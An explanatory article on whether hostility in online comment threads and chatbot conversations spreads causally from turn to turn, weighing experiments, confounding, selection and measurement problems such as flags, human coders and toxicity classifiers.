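# How hostility spreads from turn to turn in human and machine conversations

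## What does it mean for hostility to spread in a conversation?

Hostility in a conversation consists of insults, threats, contempt or personal attacks. Hostile messages tend to come in runs. A rude comment on a news site is often followed by another, and people who are rude to a chatbot in one message are often rude in the next. Sometimes the earlier rudeness causes the later rudeness, but other things can produce the same pattern, and it is hard to tell these causes apart.

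In an invented example, a local newspaper reports that the city will turn a row of parking spaces into a bike lane. Ana comments that the street has needed one for years. Ben asks where residents are supposed to park. Carla, who cycles to work, tells Ben he is an idiot who can't walk two blocks. Dev posts a link to the city's plan. Then Ben writes that cyclists are selfish morons. Each message is a turn, and Ana's comment and the four replies below it form a thread. The third and fifth turns are insults. Why did Ben write the fifth?

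The obvious explanation for Ben's hostility in the fifth comment is retaliation. Carla attacked him, so he attacked her, or at least people like her. Linguists call the general pattern reciprocity. Ben might instead have taken Carla's comment as a sign that people on this site talk to each other that way, and stopped holding back. This is norm inference, which needs no grudge and would work just as well if Carla had insulted Dev. Or Ben may have arrived angry after a row with his landlord an hour earlier. That would be mood carry-over, in which a bad mood from one event makes a person hostile in a later, unrelated exchange. A fourth possibility is shared provocation, in which one topic angers two people independently. Ben parks on that street and might have called cyclists morons even if Carla had never commented, and Carla may have been just as angry about the street for her own reasons.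 Finally, selection concerns who is in the thread at all. Articles about bike lanes may draw people who insult others on every subject, and milder readers may see the third comment and leave.

Hostility spreads in a conversation when one participant's hostility causes, rather than just precedes, hostility in a later turn. A useful test is to imagine that a moderator had deleted Carla's comment before Ben saw it. The fifth comment would disappear too if Ben was hitting back or following her lead, but it would stay if the bike lane alone made him angry. The row with the landlord is an unusual case because any hostility that spread from it came from a different conversation. Selection is also unusual, since Carla's insult might drive out the mild readers and leave the thread harsher without making anyone angrier. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and experiments on people support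 more than one.

### Clusters without influence

Shared provocation can look exactly like spread. Suppose half of all threads are on calm topics, where 2% of comments are hostile, and half are on heated topics, where 20% are. Suppose also that commenters don't influence each other, so within a thread, a comment is equally likely to be hostile whatever came before it. Now take 10,000 pairs of neighbouring comments, half from each kind of thread.

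| | Calm threads | Heated threads | All threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comment hostile | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| First hostile, next hostile | 2 | 200 | 202 |
| First comment civil | 4,900 | 4,000 | 8,900 |
| First civil, next hostile | 98 | 800 | 898 |

After a hostile comment, the next one is hostile in 202 of 1,100 cases, or about 18%. After a civil comment, it is hostile in 898 of 8,900 cases, or about 10%. When the threads are pooled, hostility is therefore nearly twice as likely after a hostile comment, even though no comment affected another. The difference arises because a hostile comment is a clue to the topic. Of the 1,100 hostile first comments, 1,000 come from heated threads, so the comments that follow them probably do too.

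If the rate of hostility differs between threads, with mean m and variance v, then the chance of a hostile comment is m + v/m after a hostile one and m − v/(1 − m) after a civil one. These two chances are equal only when every thread has the same rate. In the invented threads, m is 0.11 and v is 0.0081. Those threads also show what looks like a dose effect. The fifth comment is hostile 7.5% of the time when none of the first four is hostile, 17% when one is, and about 20% when two are.

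Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, analysed 1.25 million real news comments with ratings from crowd workers. Replies to toxic comments were 2.4 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments, compared with 1.8 times in the invented threads. In Yue's data, 7.6% of comments were toxic. If threads' own rates varied around that average with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, then by the rule above, this variation would produce the whole 2.4 ratio even if no comment influenced another. That doesn't mean it did, but the ratio alone can't rule it out.

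Hostility probably doesn't vary that much between broad topics. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) found that CNN.com readers reported close to 4% of comments in sections such as health and sport, and close to 2% in politics and tech. With those two rates, the rule gives only a small gap, 3.3% against 3.0%. Single articles can differ far more than whole sections, though, so Cheng and colleagues also compared threads under the same article, one with a reported opening comment and one without. This controls for the article but not for the people, who still choose which thread to join.

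Selection would produce the same table if the heated threads were simply the ones that attract rude people. Chatbot data show selection unusually clearly, because a user sends the first message before the model has written anything. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, found that the share of first messages a classifier marked as harassment ranged from 0.2% for one model to 7% for another.

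Social scientists face both problems when they study friends who gain weight or take up smoking together. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, from environmental confounding, in which connected people share surroundings that affect them. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observational data can't in general separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. An experimenter who randomly chooses which people see the insult needs far fewer assumptions.

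### How researchers measure hostility

Studying how hostility spreads requires someone to identify the hostile comments. The easiest way is to let readers do it with the "report" or "flag" button. Cheng and colleagues used these flags to measure trolling in 16.5 million CNN.com comments. Trolling is a wider category than hostility, and their definition covers posts that are offensive, irrelevant or meant to provoke anger, whoever writes them. In a related experiment, they counted an off-topic remark about Ted Cruz's chances of becoming president as trolling.

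To check the flags, two experts read 500 of the comments, half of them flagged. The paper reports a precision (the share of flagged comments that were trolling) of 0.66 and a recall (the share of trolling that readers had flagged) of 0.94. But it concludes that almost all flagged comments were trolling and that some trolling went unflagged, which would fit the two numbers if they were swapped. Either way, readers had flagged well under half of the trolling once the sample is weighted to match the whole site, where only 3.5% of comments were flagged.

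Which side a comment attacks also affects whether readers flag it. In five experiments reported in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025), Americans read made-up comments attacking one side or the other on party politics, vaccination, climate change or abortion. Participants flagged about half of the abusive comments, and were between 17% and 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than abuse of the other. People probably report less in daily life. The paper cites a 2023 figure from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful thing they came across. Flags can also mislead studies of spread, because one offended reader who flags many comments in a thread will leave a cluster of flags there, even if the comments are no worse than those in the next thread.

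Human coding is slower and usually better. Trained coders or paid crowd workers read each comment against a written definition, and researchers check how well they agree, often with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), coders labeled toxicity and target separately, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.78. The target label helps distinguish payback, which requires an attack on the attacker, from norm inference, which doesn't. *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.83 for two people who judged YouTube comments.

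However, agreement between coders doesn't settle what a comment meant. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that ratings depend on whether the rater belongs to the group being discussed. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. How much hostility appears to spread also depends on how comments are rated. Yue's ratio of 2.4 falls to 1.6 when a single rater judges each comment, because random mistakes obscure the pattern. On a subset of the replies, the ratio was 2.5 when raters saw each comment alone and 3.4 when they also saw the comment above it.

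To measure hostility across millions of comments, researchers mostly rely on a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how rude or harmful a text is, regardless of its target. The score has usually come from Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study Perspective and point out that it scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in answer to what. The score is also not a probability, so 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of readers would object.

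Sarcasm gets past such tools easily. One participant in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues wrote, "You sound very white, and very male. Must be nice." No word in it is an insult. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services missed hateful statements that lacked trigger words, and Muminovic found that three language models from 2024 and 2025 also struggled with sarcasm and coded insults. When someone answers an open insult with sarcasm, a tool that misses the sarcasm records hostility followed by civility and fails to count the spread.

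Quoted abuse causes the reverse mistake. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on replies that repeat a hateful claim in order to reject it, such as one that traces the charge of Jewish greed to medieval stereotypes. Perspective's toxicity score marked 20% of these replies as hateful. In a thread, this error makes hostility appear to spread when it hasn't, because the objection always comes after the abuse it quotes.

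Language models are now replacing human raters, and they make an error of their own. Yue found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are replying to someone. Toxicity therefore seemed to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply when Haiku rated the comments, but fell slightly by the crowd's ratings.

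Hostility toward chatbots is also hard to measure because a user can request abusive text without abusing the chatbot. Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors over 1.5 million user messages from 2023. One was a list of word patterns for insults, threats and pressure directed at the assistant, and the other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which assesses the content of a text. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.12). Of 223 messages that only the classifier had marked as harassment, 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the rest asked for toxic material, such as racist jokes. The word list wrongly flagged quotations, fiction and roleplay, and only 38% of its matches in a test sample were correct. Correcting for these errors cut the estimated share of user messages that mistreat the assistant from 3.0% to 0.9%.

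### How a chatbot produces a turn

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues text. In the first stage of training, which Anthropic's *Glossary* calls pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of writing to predict the next word from the words before it. A model at that stage can continue a quarrel as readily as a recipe, though some developers first remove text that a toxicity classifier has flagged. Developers then turn the model into an assistant by training it on more examples and using people's rankings of alternative texts to make it favour the kind they prefer. Anthropic aims for an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless, and "harmless" includes not being offensive. This later training thus adds a habit of politeness to a model that can already continue whatever text it receives.

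When a user sends a message, the model receives it together with the whole conversation so far. This text and the reply must fit in the context window, the stretch of text a model can read as it writes. The model writes its reply one word or piece of a word at a time, adding each to the text before choosing the next. The choice usually involves some randomness, so the same conversation can lead to different replies. The finished reply then becomes part of the input for the next turn, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains. An insult in the third message is therefore still there, word for word, when the model writes its thirtieth, unless the conversation has outgrown the window and the software has dropped the oldest part. Anything in the model that acts like a mood or a grudge has to come from that text and from training.

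By default, nothing persists from one conversation to the next, because a new conversation doesn't include the old text and ordinary use doesn't alter the model. A memory feature stores material outside the model and later puts some of it back into the context window, so a quarrel in one conversation may affect replies in another. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, an update on 10 April 2025 let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations in this way, in addition to the notes the user asked it to save. It doesn't keep every detail, and according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can switch the feature off or open a temporary chat, which creates no memories and can ignore existing ones.

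## Do a bad mood and hostile comments make ordinary people hostile?

Cheng and colleagues argue that trolling, which many people blame on a small group of unpleasant individuals, also comes from ordinary people who bring a bad mood into the conversation from elsewhere or have just seen others troll. They tested both causes in one experiment and then looked for the same effects in their CNN.com data.

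### The quiz experiment

The researchers recruited 667 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. They said they were trying out a new qualification test, which workers on the site take seriously because many better-paid tasks require a qualification. Everyone had five minutes to answer 15 questions. One group got easy questions, such as unscrambling PAPHY ("happy"), and the other got hard ones, such as unscrambling DEANYON ("annoyed"). Each person then saw their score next to a supposed average of eight. The easy group averaged 11.2 correct answers and the hard group 1.9. On a mood questionnaire right afterwards, the hard group reported more anger, tension, depression, confusion and fatigue.

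Next, everyone read a short article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders in the 2016 Democratic primaries. Half the participants saw three harmless comments below the article, including one from a woman who thought a candidate's sex was no reason to vote for her. The other half saw three trolling comments, including one that called Clinton "a lying, abuse-enabling, soon-to-be felon". Everyone had to post at least one comment.

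Crossing the two quizzes with the two sets of comments gives four conditions. Cheng and colleagues set up eight separate copies of the discussion for each condition, 32 in all, with about 21 people in each copy. Participants could read and answer earlier participants in their own copy, but not those in other copies. With only one copy per condition, a single early outburst could have distorted the result. Researchers could run the same four-condition design on a language model.

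The participants wrote 791 comments. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, labeled each comment as trolling or not. They were not told which condition each comment came from.

| Quiz | Opening comments | Trolling observed | Sum of coefficients | Odds | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Harmless | 35% | −0.70 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Hard | Harmless | 49% | −0.06 | 0.94 | 49% |
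| Easy | Hostile | 47% | −0.18 | 0.84 | 46% |
| Hard | Hostile | 68% | 0.87 | 2.39 | 70% |

The paper's running text swaps the two middle percentages, but its statistical model agrees with the table. That model is a logistic regression, which works with odds. The odds of trolling are the chance that a comment is trolling divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. The model adds up coefficients to get the natural logarithm of the odds:

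log-odds = −0.70 + 0.64 (if the quiz was hard) + 0.52 (if the comments were hostile) + 0.41 (if both)

For someone who had the hard quiz and the hostile comments, the sum is 0.87. Raising e to that power gives odds of 2.39, and 2.39 divided by 3.39 is a probability of 70%. The model's figures differ slightly from the observed ones because the model also accounts for some people trolling more than others regardless of condition. The last column shows the probabilities for a person with an average tendency to troll.

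Exponentiating a coefficient gives its multiplier on the odds. With harmless comments, the hard quiz multiplied the odds of trolling by e^0.64, or about 1.9. After an easy quiz, hostile comments multiplied the odds by e^0.52, or about 1.7. The difference between these two effects is much smaller than their margins of error, so the experiment doesn't show that mood matters more than context.

The experiment is also too small to show whether the two factors amplify each other, which would mean that an angry person is especially easy to provoke. The last coefficient, 0.41, is the extra effect of having both factors at once. Its standard error is 0.33, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 1.06. The combination could therefore do anything from reducing the odds by a fifth to multiplying them by an extra 2.9. If the extra effect were zero and the other coefficients stayed the same,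 the predicted probability with both factors would be 61% instead of 70%, so most of the rise from 35% to 68% can be explained without amplification.

### How far the experiment supports its conclusion

The size of the effect is a good argument against blaming a few habitual trolls. The experimenters decided who got which quiz and which comments, so habitual trolls should have been about equally common in each condition. The share of comments that were trolling rose by 33 percentage points, so the treatment must have changed roughly a third of the comments, which is more than a tiny minority could have written.

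But the definition of trolling was broad enough to include irrelevant comments, and 35% of comments counted as trolling even after an easy quiz and a harmless opening. The hard quiz made people tired and confused as well as angry, and tired people who have to write something may well write something off-topic. Cheng and colleagues also counted words that express negative emotion. After an easy quiz, these made up 1.1% of the words people wrote under harmless comments and 2.3% under hostile ones. The quiz had no significant effect on this measure. Word counts miss sarcasm, as Cheng and colleagues point out, so the quiz may still have made people nastier in ways that weren't counted. But the evidence here that hostile comments make people hostile is stronger than the evidence that a bad mood does.

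Another problem with the mood result is that everyone in a given copy of the discussion had taken the same quiz. A participant who failed the hard quiz therefore read comments from other people who had failed it, and those people trolled more. Some of the apparent effect of mood could come from reading what other annoyed people wrote. It probably isn't a large part, because comments late in a discussion were not significantly more likely to be trolling than early ones.

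One coder was an author, but this is less of a concern because neither coder knew which condition each comment came from. They could sometimes have guessed, though, because a reply may reveal that the opening comment was hostile.

The remaining doubts are about how far the result extends. Participants all read the same article, which covered a primary that people already had strong feelings about. They wrote under random usernames and were paid. Most importantly, they had to comment, whereas most readers of a real article say nothing.

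### The CNN.com comments

Cheng and colleagues studied comments that 865,248 users chose to post on CNN.com between December 2012 and August 2013. They used readers' flags to identify trolling and left out banned users to focus on everyone else. "Discussion" here means all the comments under one article, which may span many threads.

To look for mood carry-over, the researchers paired users from the same discussion who had posted equally often and had no earlier flagged comments. One user in each pair had just written a flagged comment and the other hadn't. When these users next commented in a different discussion, readers flagged 4.6% of comments from those who had just been flagged and 2.1% from the others. The researchers also ran a similar comparison for users who had only taken part in a thread where someone else's comment was flagged. The difference was much smaller, 2.2% against 1.7%.

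The paper concludes that habitual trolls are unlikely to explain this, because nobody in the comparison had a record of trolling. But a short clean record is weak evidence. The researchers got similar results when they required at least five earlier comments. Even then, someone who trolls in one comment out of ten has a 59% chance of writing five comments without trolling. The rule for threads with different rates of hostility also applies to people. If users' rates averaged 2%, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, a user's flagged comment would be followed by another 4.6% of the time even if nobody's mood carried over.

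The timing is more suggestive. After a flagged comment, a user's next comment in a new discussion was most likely to be flagged if it came within five minutes. The chance fell gradually as the gap grew, as one would expect if people calm down. A fixed tendency to troll would not produce this pattern by itself, but it could if hot-tempered people are also quicker to post again. Cheng and colleagues leave that question to future work.

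Their other evidence on mood comes from comparing the same users' comments at different hours, because earlier research on Twitter had found that people's mood is best in the morning. Readers flagged 4.1% of comments written between 6 a.m. and noon, and 4.3% of those written between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. That difference is tiny, and it could also come from tiredness, alcohol, or a different mix of readers flagging comments at night.

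The evidence on the effect of earlier comments is better. Researchers matched discussions on topic, day of the week and length, and found that 3.1% of later comments were flagged when the opening comment was flagged, compared with 1.7% when it was not. They excluded whoever wrote the opening comment, anyone who had replied to it and anyone with a flagged or deleted comment in earlier discussions. When the first three comments were all flagged, the later rate was 7.1%.

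Comparing threads under the same article gave a similar result. After a flagged opening comment, readers flagged 9.6% of the later comments by other people, compared with 5.9% in the other threads. Differences between articles can't explain this gap, but selection still could.

The chance that a comment was flagged rose with the number of earlier flags in the thread. When the fifth comment came from someone new to the thread, it had a 2% chance of being flagged if none of the first four comments were flagged, 7% if one was, and 49% if all four were.

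This pattern could mean that hostility builds on itself, but a mixture of calm and heated threads could also produce the same three figures. Suppose commenters never influence each other, and 97% of threads have a flag rate of 2% while the other 3% have a rate of 49%. The fifth comment would then be flagged about 2% of the time if none of the first four were flagged, 6.5% if one was and 49% if all four were. The average rate across all threads would be 3.4%, close to the real site's 3.5%. Flag rates in real threads surely vary more smoothly than this.

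A mixture of threads, each with its own fixed rate of flagged comments, can't explain why the order of comments mattered. When exactly one of the first four comments was flagged, the fifth was more likely to be flagged if that comment was the fourth than if it was the first. So something changed within the thread. People may react most to what they have just read, but a new subtopic could also have annoyed two people in a row, or one reader may have flagged neighbouring comments in a single sitting. Later commenters also may not have seen some of the flagged comments, because moderators eventually deleted 79% of them.

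### Predicting who will troll

Finally, Cheng and colleagues asked whether the situation or the person better predicts trolling. They trained models to predict which comments readers would flag, using a sample of 116,026 comments, half of them flagged. They measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen flagged comment a higher score than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect model earns 1.

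| What the model used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Time of day and day of the week | 0.53 |
| Topic of the article | 0.58 |
| User's most recent activity in other discussions | 0.60 |
| User's identity | 0.66 |
| User's whole record of flags | 0.66 |
| The previous five comments in the discussion | 0.74 |
| Everything | 0.78 |

The previous comments predicted trolling better than the user's identity did, and the paper concludes that trolling is more situational than innate. The information about previous comments included whether the same user had written them, so "context" was partly about the person. But this can't be the main reason for the result, because the AUC was still 0.75 for users who were new to the discussion.

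The bigger problem is that the comparison was biased against identity as a predictor. The sample contained 45,895 users with about two and a half comments each, which is too few to learn a person's habits. The previous comments may influence the next commenter, but they also reflect how annoying the article is and what kind of people it has attracted. They could therefore predict hostility well without causing it.

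Cheng and colleagues also found that 26% of flagged comments came from users with no earlier flags. That figure probably overstates ordinary people's share, because it includes the first flagged comment of every habitual troll, and because the data began in December 2012 and leaves out any flags before then.

### Have other experiments found the same thing?

Hostile comments mostly do make ordinary people more hostile. To avoid relying on a single article, Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021), in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, drew Facebook posts from a large pool of real news stories. They showed three posts each to 2,200 Americans, a sample that closely resembled the national population. For each post, they randomly decided whether to include its two most-liked comments, then asked participants what comment they would write. Relatively civil comments made no significant difference,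 but the most toxic ones raised the average toxicity score of participants' own comments from 0.21 to 0.33.

Toxicity rose by about half a standard deviation, across many topics. But people who saw the comments could reply to them, while everyone else could only reply to the article. Some of the extra toxicity may have come from people snapping back at rude commenters, which still counts as spread but involves little copying.

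Yadin, Yahav and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving the Ethical Tension Between Creating a Civil Environment and Facilitating Free Expression Online*, came closer to repeating the original comment manipulation. They had 1,000 people comment on one of five articles after reading either four civil comments or the same four plus two uncivil ones. After only civil comments, 17.5% of participants wrote something uncivil, compared with 24.7% when the uncivil comments were at the top of the list and 27.7% when they were at the bottom, just above where people wrote. In their statistical model, the odds of writing something uncivil rose by a factor of about 1.6 with the uncivil comments at the top and 1.9 with them at the bottom. Cheng and colleagues found a factor of 1.7.

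With the uncivil comments in the middle, the figure was 20.7%, not significantly different from 17.5%. Yadin and colleagues suggest websites put uncivil comments there. That advice is premature, because the middle wasn't significantly better than the top either. Their three coders also agreed poorly at first (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and settled their differences by discussion. The results for the top and bottom positions fit what they found on an Israeli website, where a comment was more likely to be uncivil if the first comment under the article was uncivil, or if any of the three comments just before it was.

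Kim and colleagues list three earlier experiments that found hostility spreading between comments, including the one by Cheng and colleagues, and three that didn't. Most of the six used a single issue and comments that the researchers had written or edited, so it isn't surprising that their results differ.

A field experiment best addresses the problem of forced commenting. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid other people's toxic posts and comments for six weeks. It hid only 7% of the material this group would have seen, but cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

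These people wrote what they wanted, when they wanted, on their usual sites. The topics they saw barely changed, so seeing less politics is unlikely to explain the result. They were heavy desktop users, mostly recruited through Twitter ads, and may not be typical. The experiment shows that hostile comments had been causing some of their hostility, but not whether they became milder or simply had fewer insults to answer.

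The effect of mood has much less support. In *Troll story* (2023), a preregistered study of personality and trolling, the researchers made some participants feel socially excluded. They expected this to increase people's motivation to troll immediately afterwards, but found no effect. Sadism was the only predictor that held up in their robustness check. The study measured motivation to troll rather than trolling itself, and exclusion may not irritate people the way failing a test does. Even so, the evidence that a bad mood from one event causes hostility in an unrelated conversation comes largely from one quiz and from CNN.com data that have other plausible explanations.

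### Ordinary people or a hostile minority?

The opposing view is that some people are hostile both online and offline. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, ran eight studies with 8,434 participants and found that hostile political discussions were mostly the work of people with a strong drive for status, who are drawn to politics and are just as hostile offline. Their behaviour may simply be more visible online. The studies found little support for the popular explanation that political arguments seem worse online because people are built for face-to-face conversation and behave worse without it. Petersen and Bor (2022), in *Hostility in political debates online and offline*, add that both the offenders and their victims are mainly young men. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202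 people in 30 countries and also found that people who were hostile online tended to be hostile offline.

This is good evidence that people differ in lasting ways, and a reason to doubt that commenting online turns kind people into trolls. But Bor and Petersen compared online with offline behaviour, whereas the quiz experiment by Cheng and colleagues compared a calm discussion with a hostile one. Someone who is equally rude online and offline may still be ruder in both settings when others are hostile first.

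Data on whole platforms also seem to support the view that a small minority of users produces most of the hostility. Qayyum, Zhao and colleagues report in *A longitudinal study of the top 1% toxic Twitter profiles* that a very small number of profiles generate most of the toxicity on Twitter. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* that Americans thought about 41% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, while the true figure over 18 months was 3.1%. Those accounts wrote a third of all content on the site, toxic or not.

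The 3.1% figure depends heavily on the cutoff for severe toxicity, which was a score of at least 0.9 on Perspective's scale. With a cutoff of 0.7, the share of accounts rises to 20.6%, and with 0.5 it is 33.1%. So a small minority posts the worst abuse, but a third of accounts have posted at least something milder that the classifier still detects. Cheng and colleagues used a broad definition of trolling that included sarcasm and irrelevant remarks, so part of the disagreement about who trolls comes from differences in how trolling is defined.

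According to the Reddit figures, each account in this minority also wrote about 16 times as much as an average account outside it. Someone who comments more has more chances to lose their temper once, so some of these accounts may belong to ordinary people who post a lot.

Kim and colleagues measured both selection and influence in one study. Real Facebook comments had an average toxicity score of 0.33, compared with 0.19 for comments that their representative sample wrote about the same articles. That gap of 0.14 is slightly larger than the 0.12 effect of seeing the worst comments, but selection may not explain all of it. Within the survey, frequent Facebook commenters were only slightly more toxic than people who never comment on politics there, and even those who said they post comments were generally milder than the real Facebook commenters. People may behave better in a survey, or live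 arguments may make them more toxic.

In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform, Kalra (2025) replaced personalised recommendations with random ones, which cut exposure to toxic posts by 27%. Users nevertheless shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts, which suggests that some of them have a taste for such material and don't depend on an algorithm to supply it. This supports the role of disposition, but it concerns sharing posts rather than insulting people, so it doesn't contradict the browser experiment.

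Forced commenting is a problem in this dispute too. When Yadin and colleagues asked a separate group whether they would comment on an article like theirs in real life, only 8% to 13% said yes. The experiments therefore show mostly how people would behave if they joined conversations they normally stay out of. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes a four-week Reddit experiment in which people who found a discussion toxic tended to stay silent, while active users who felt the same way commented more. If that holds elsewhere, a larger share of the comments in hostile discussions comes from the people most willing to fight. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Yadin and colleagues found that hostile comments changed how many people said they would comment, but survey answers may poorly predict what people do over four weeks.

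Both views can be right about the same website. For example, 97 of a site's 100 accounts might belong to mild people who each write one comment, with a 1% chance of it being hostile in a calm discussion. The other three might belong to hostile people who each write 16 comments, with a 20% chance of each being hostile. If the discussion turns nasty and this multiplies everyone's odds of being hostile by 1.7, as in the quiz experiment, the mild people's rate rises from 1% to 1.7% and the hostile people's from 20% to 30%. Although everyone's odds rise by the same factor, the three hostile people write about seven-eighths of the extra hostile comments.

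## Do hostile threads get steadily worse?

On average, threads that turn hostile don't keep getting more hostile. Long threads contain a larger share of hostile comments than short ones, but they tend to start out that way. This doesn't rule out hostile comments making the people who read them more hostile, since hostility can pass from one comment to the next without building up over the whole thread.

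### Why are long threads more hostile?

Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms, ranging from Usenet, a discussion system older than the web, to Facebook and Twitter. They divided the comments into 25 datasets by platform and topic, and counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity score was above 0.6. In almost every dataset, longer threads had a larger share of toxic comments; the one clear exception was politics on Usenet.

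In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) found the same thing in 1.18 million conversations about five American news outlets and 1,430 candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. They drew each conversation as a tree, with the original tweet at the root and each reply attached to the tweet it answered. Conversations with larger, wider and deeper trees were more toxic.

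Big trees are usually deep as well, so the result for depth may partly reflect their size. Saveski and colleagues therefore also compared trees of similar size. Among large trees, those made up of long back-and-forth exchanges were less toxic than those in which many people replied directly to the original tweet. So the typical toxic conversation on Twitter probably involves many people attacking one person, such as a politician, rather than two people provoking each other.

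None of this shows that any thread got worse. Take the invented calm and heated threads from earlier, where 2% and 20% of comments are hostile, and suppose that calm threads end after 10 comments, heated ones run to 50, and no commenter influences another. If a researcher averages all the threads by position, 11% of the first ten comments are hostile, compared with 20% of later comments. The average nearly doubles only because the calm threads have ended.

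Researchers can avoid this mistake by following a fixed set of threads from beginning to end. In the invented data, the threads that reach 50 comments are 20% hostile throughout.

A thread can also become more hostile because its milder participants leave. Suppose ten people are arguing and all write equally often. Eight of them are hostile in 5% of their comments and the other two in 40%, so 12% of all comments are hostile. If six of the milder people leave, the figure rises to 22.5%, even though everyone who stays behaves exactly as before.

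A simple formula separates the two kinds of change. Let w be the share of comments that each group writes, and h the proportion of that group's comments that are hostile. Then, adding over the groups:

change in hostility = Σ (change in w × average h) + Σ (average w × change in h)

Each average is of the start and end values. The first sum measures changes in who is writing, and the second measures changes in how they behave. In the example, the first sum is 10.5 percentage points and the second is zero. To estimate the second sum in real data, researchers have to compare what each person wrote early on with what the same person wrote later. Even then, a rise would not prove that hostility had spread, because people might have become angrier when the subject changed.

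### What happens when researchers follow the same threads?

Avalle and colleagues divided each long thread chronologically into 21 equal parts and averaged the share of toxic comments in each part across all the threads. The average stayed nearly flat throughout. Across the 25 datasets, the change from start to end ranged from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.5, with a median rise of 0.2. Since long threads are more toxic than short ones overall but barely change on average, they must usually be more toxic from the start.

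One likely reason longer threads are more toxic is that divisive subjects keep people arguing. In four of the datasets, Avalle and colleagues could estimate some users' politics from the news outlets whose posts they liked. People in longer threads had a wider range of political views, and toxicity rose with that range. This fits the idea that a divisive subject makes threads both longer and more hostile. However, hostility may also make threads longer, because people may come back to answer an insult. Comparing threads of different lengths can't show whether the hostility or the length came first.

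A flat average may include some threads that get worse and others that improve. Avalle and colleagues also found that, in all but one dataset, toxicity was higher when comments were arriving fastest than just before. In most datasets it then fell, though usually not to its earlier level. Threads reach this peak in activity at different points, so averaging many of them would smooth out these rises in toxicity. A long thread may therefore get much worse for a while without getting steadily worse.

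Avalle and colleagues concluded that toxicity doesn't, on average, put people off taking part in a thread. They divided the number of different people writing in each part of a thread by the number of comments there. This ratio fell as threads went on, which means that fewer people were writing more comments each, but it fell in much the same way in toxic and non-toxic threads.

That conclusion is too strong for the measure. The ratio doesn't identify who left, and it would stay the same if a hostile newcomer replaced each mild person who left. The paper acknowledges that the ratio also can't count people who read the first few insults and decided not to join. In the four-week Reddit experiment described earlier, people who found a discussion toxic tended to stay silent.

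Sorting commenters into groups doesn't help if hostility is part of how the groups are defined. In *The Chilling* (2025), a study of about three million tweets by journalists and the people replying to them, a reply had to be non-toxic to count as supportive. If a supporter lost their temper, the angry reply would not count as a supporter's, so a change in one person's behaviour would look like a change in who was writing.

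Few studies follow the same people over time. *Ethnic Insults in YouTube Comments*, which covers the period of Germany's "refugee crisis", comes closest. More ethnic insults in earlier comments raised the prevalence of such insults in later ones by 2 percentage points. The researchers also built a panel of very active users to estimate how much selection mattered. This design is better than comparing whole threads, but very active users may not be typical, and the same person may comment on an infuriating video one day and a dull one the next.

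*Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) covers a much longer period, following users through nearly 500 million comments on Reddit and Wikipedia. Before 2013, users tended to become less toxic the longer they had been on the site, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. The reversal, whatever its cause, is hard to reconcile with the idea that taking part in online discussions inevitably makes people nastier.

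### How can hostility spread without building up?

An insult can affect the next reply without having much effect on the tenth, so threads where hostility stays level are consistent with the experiments in which hostile comments made people more hostile.

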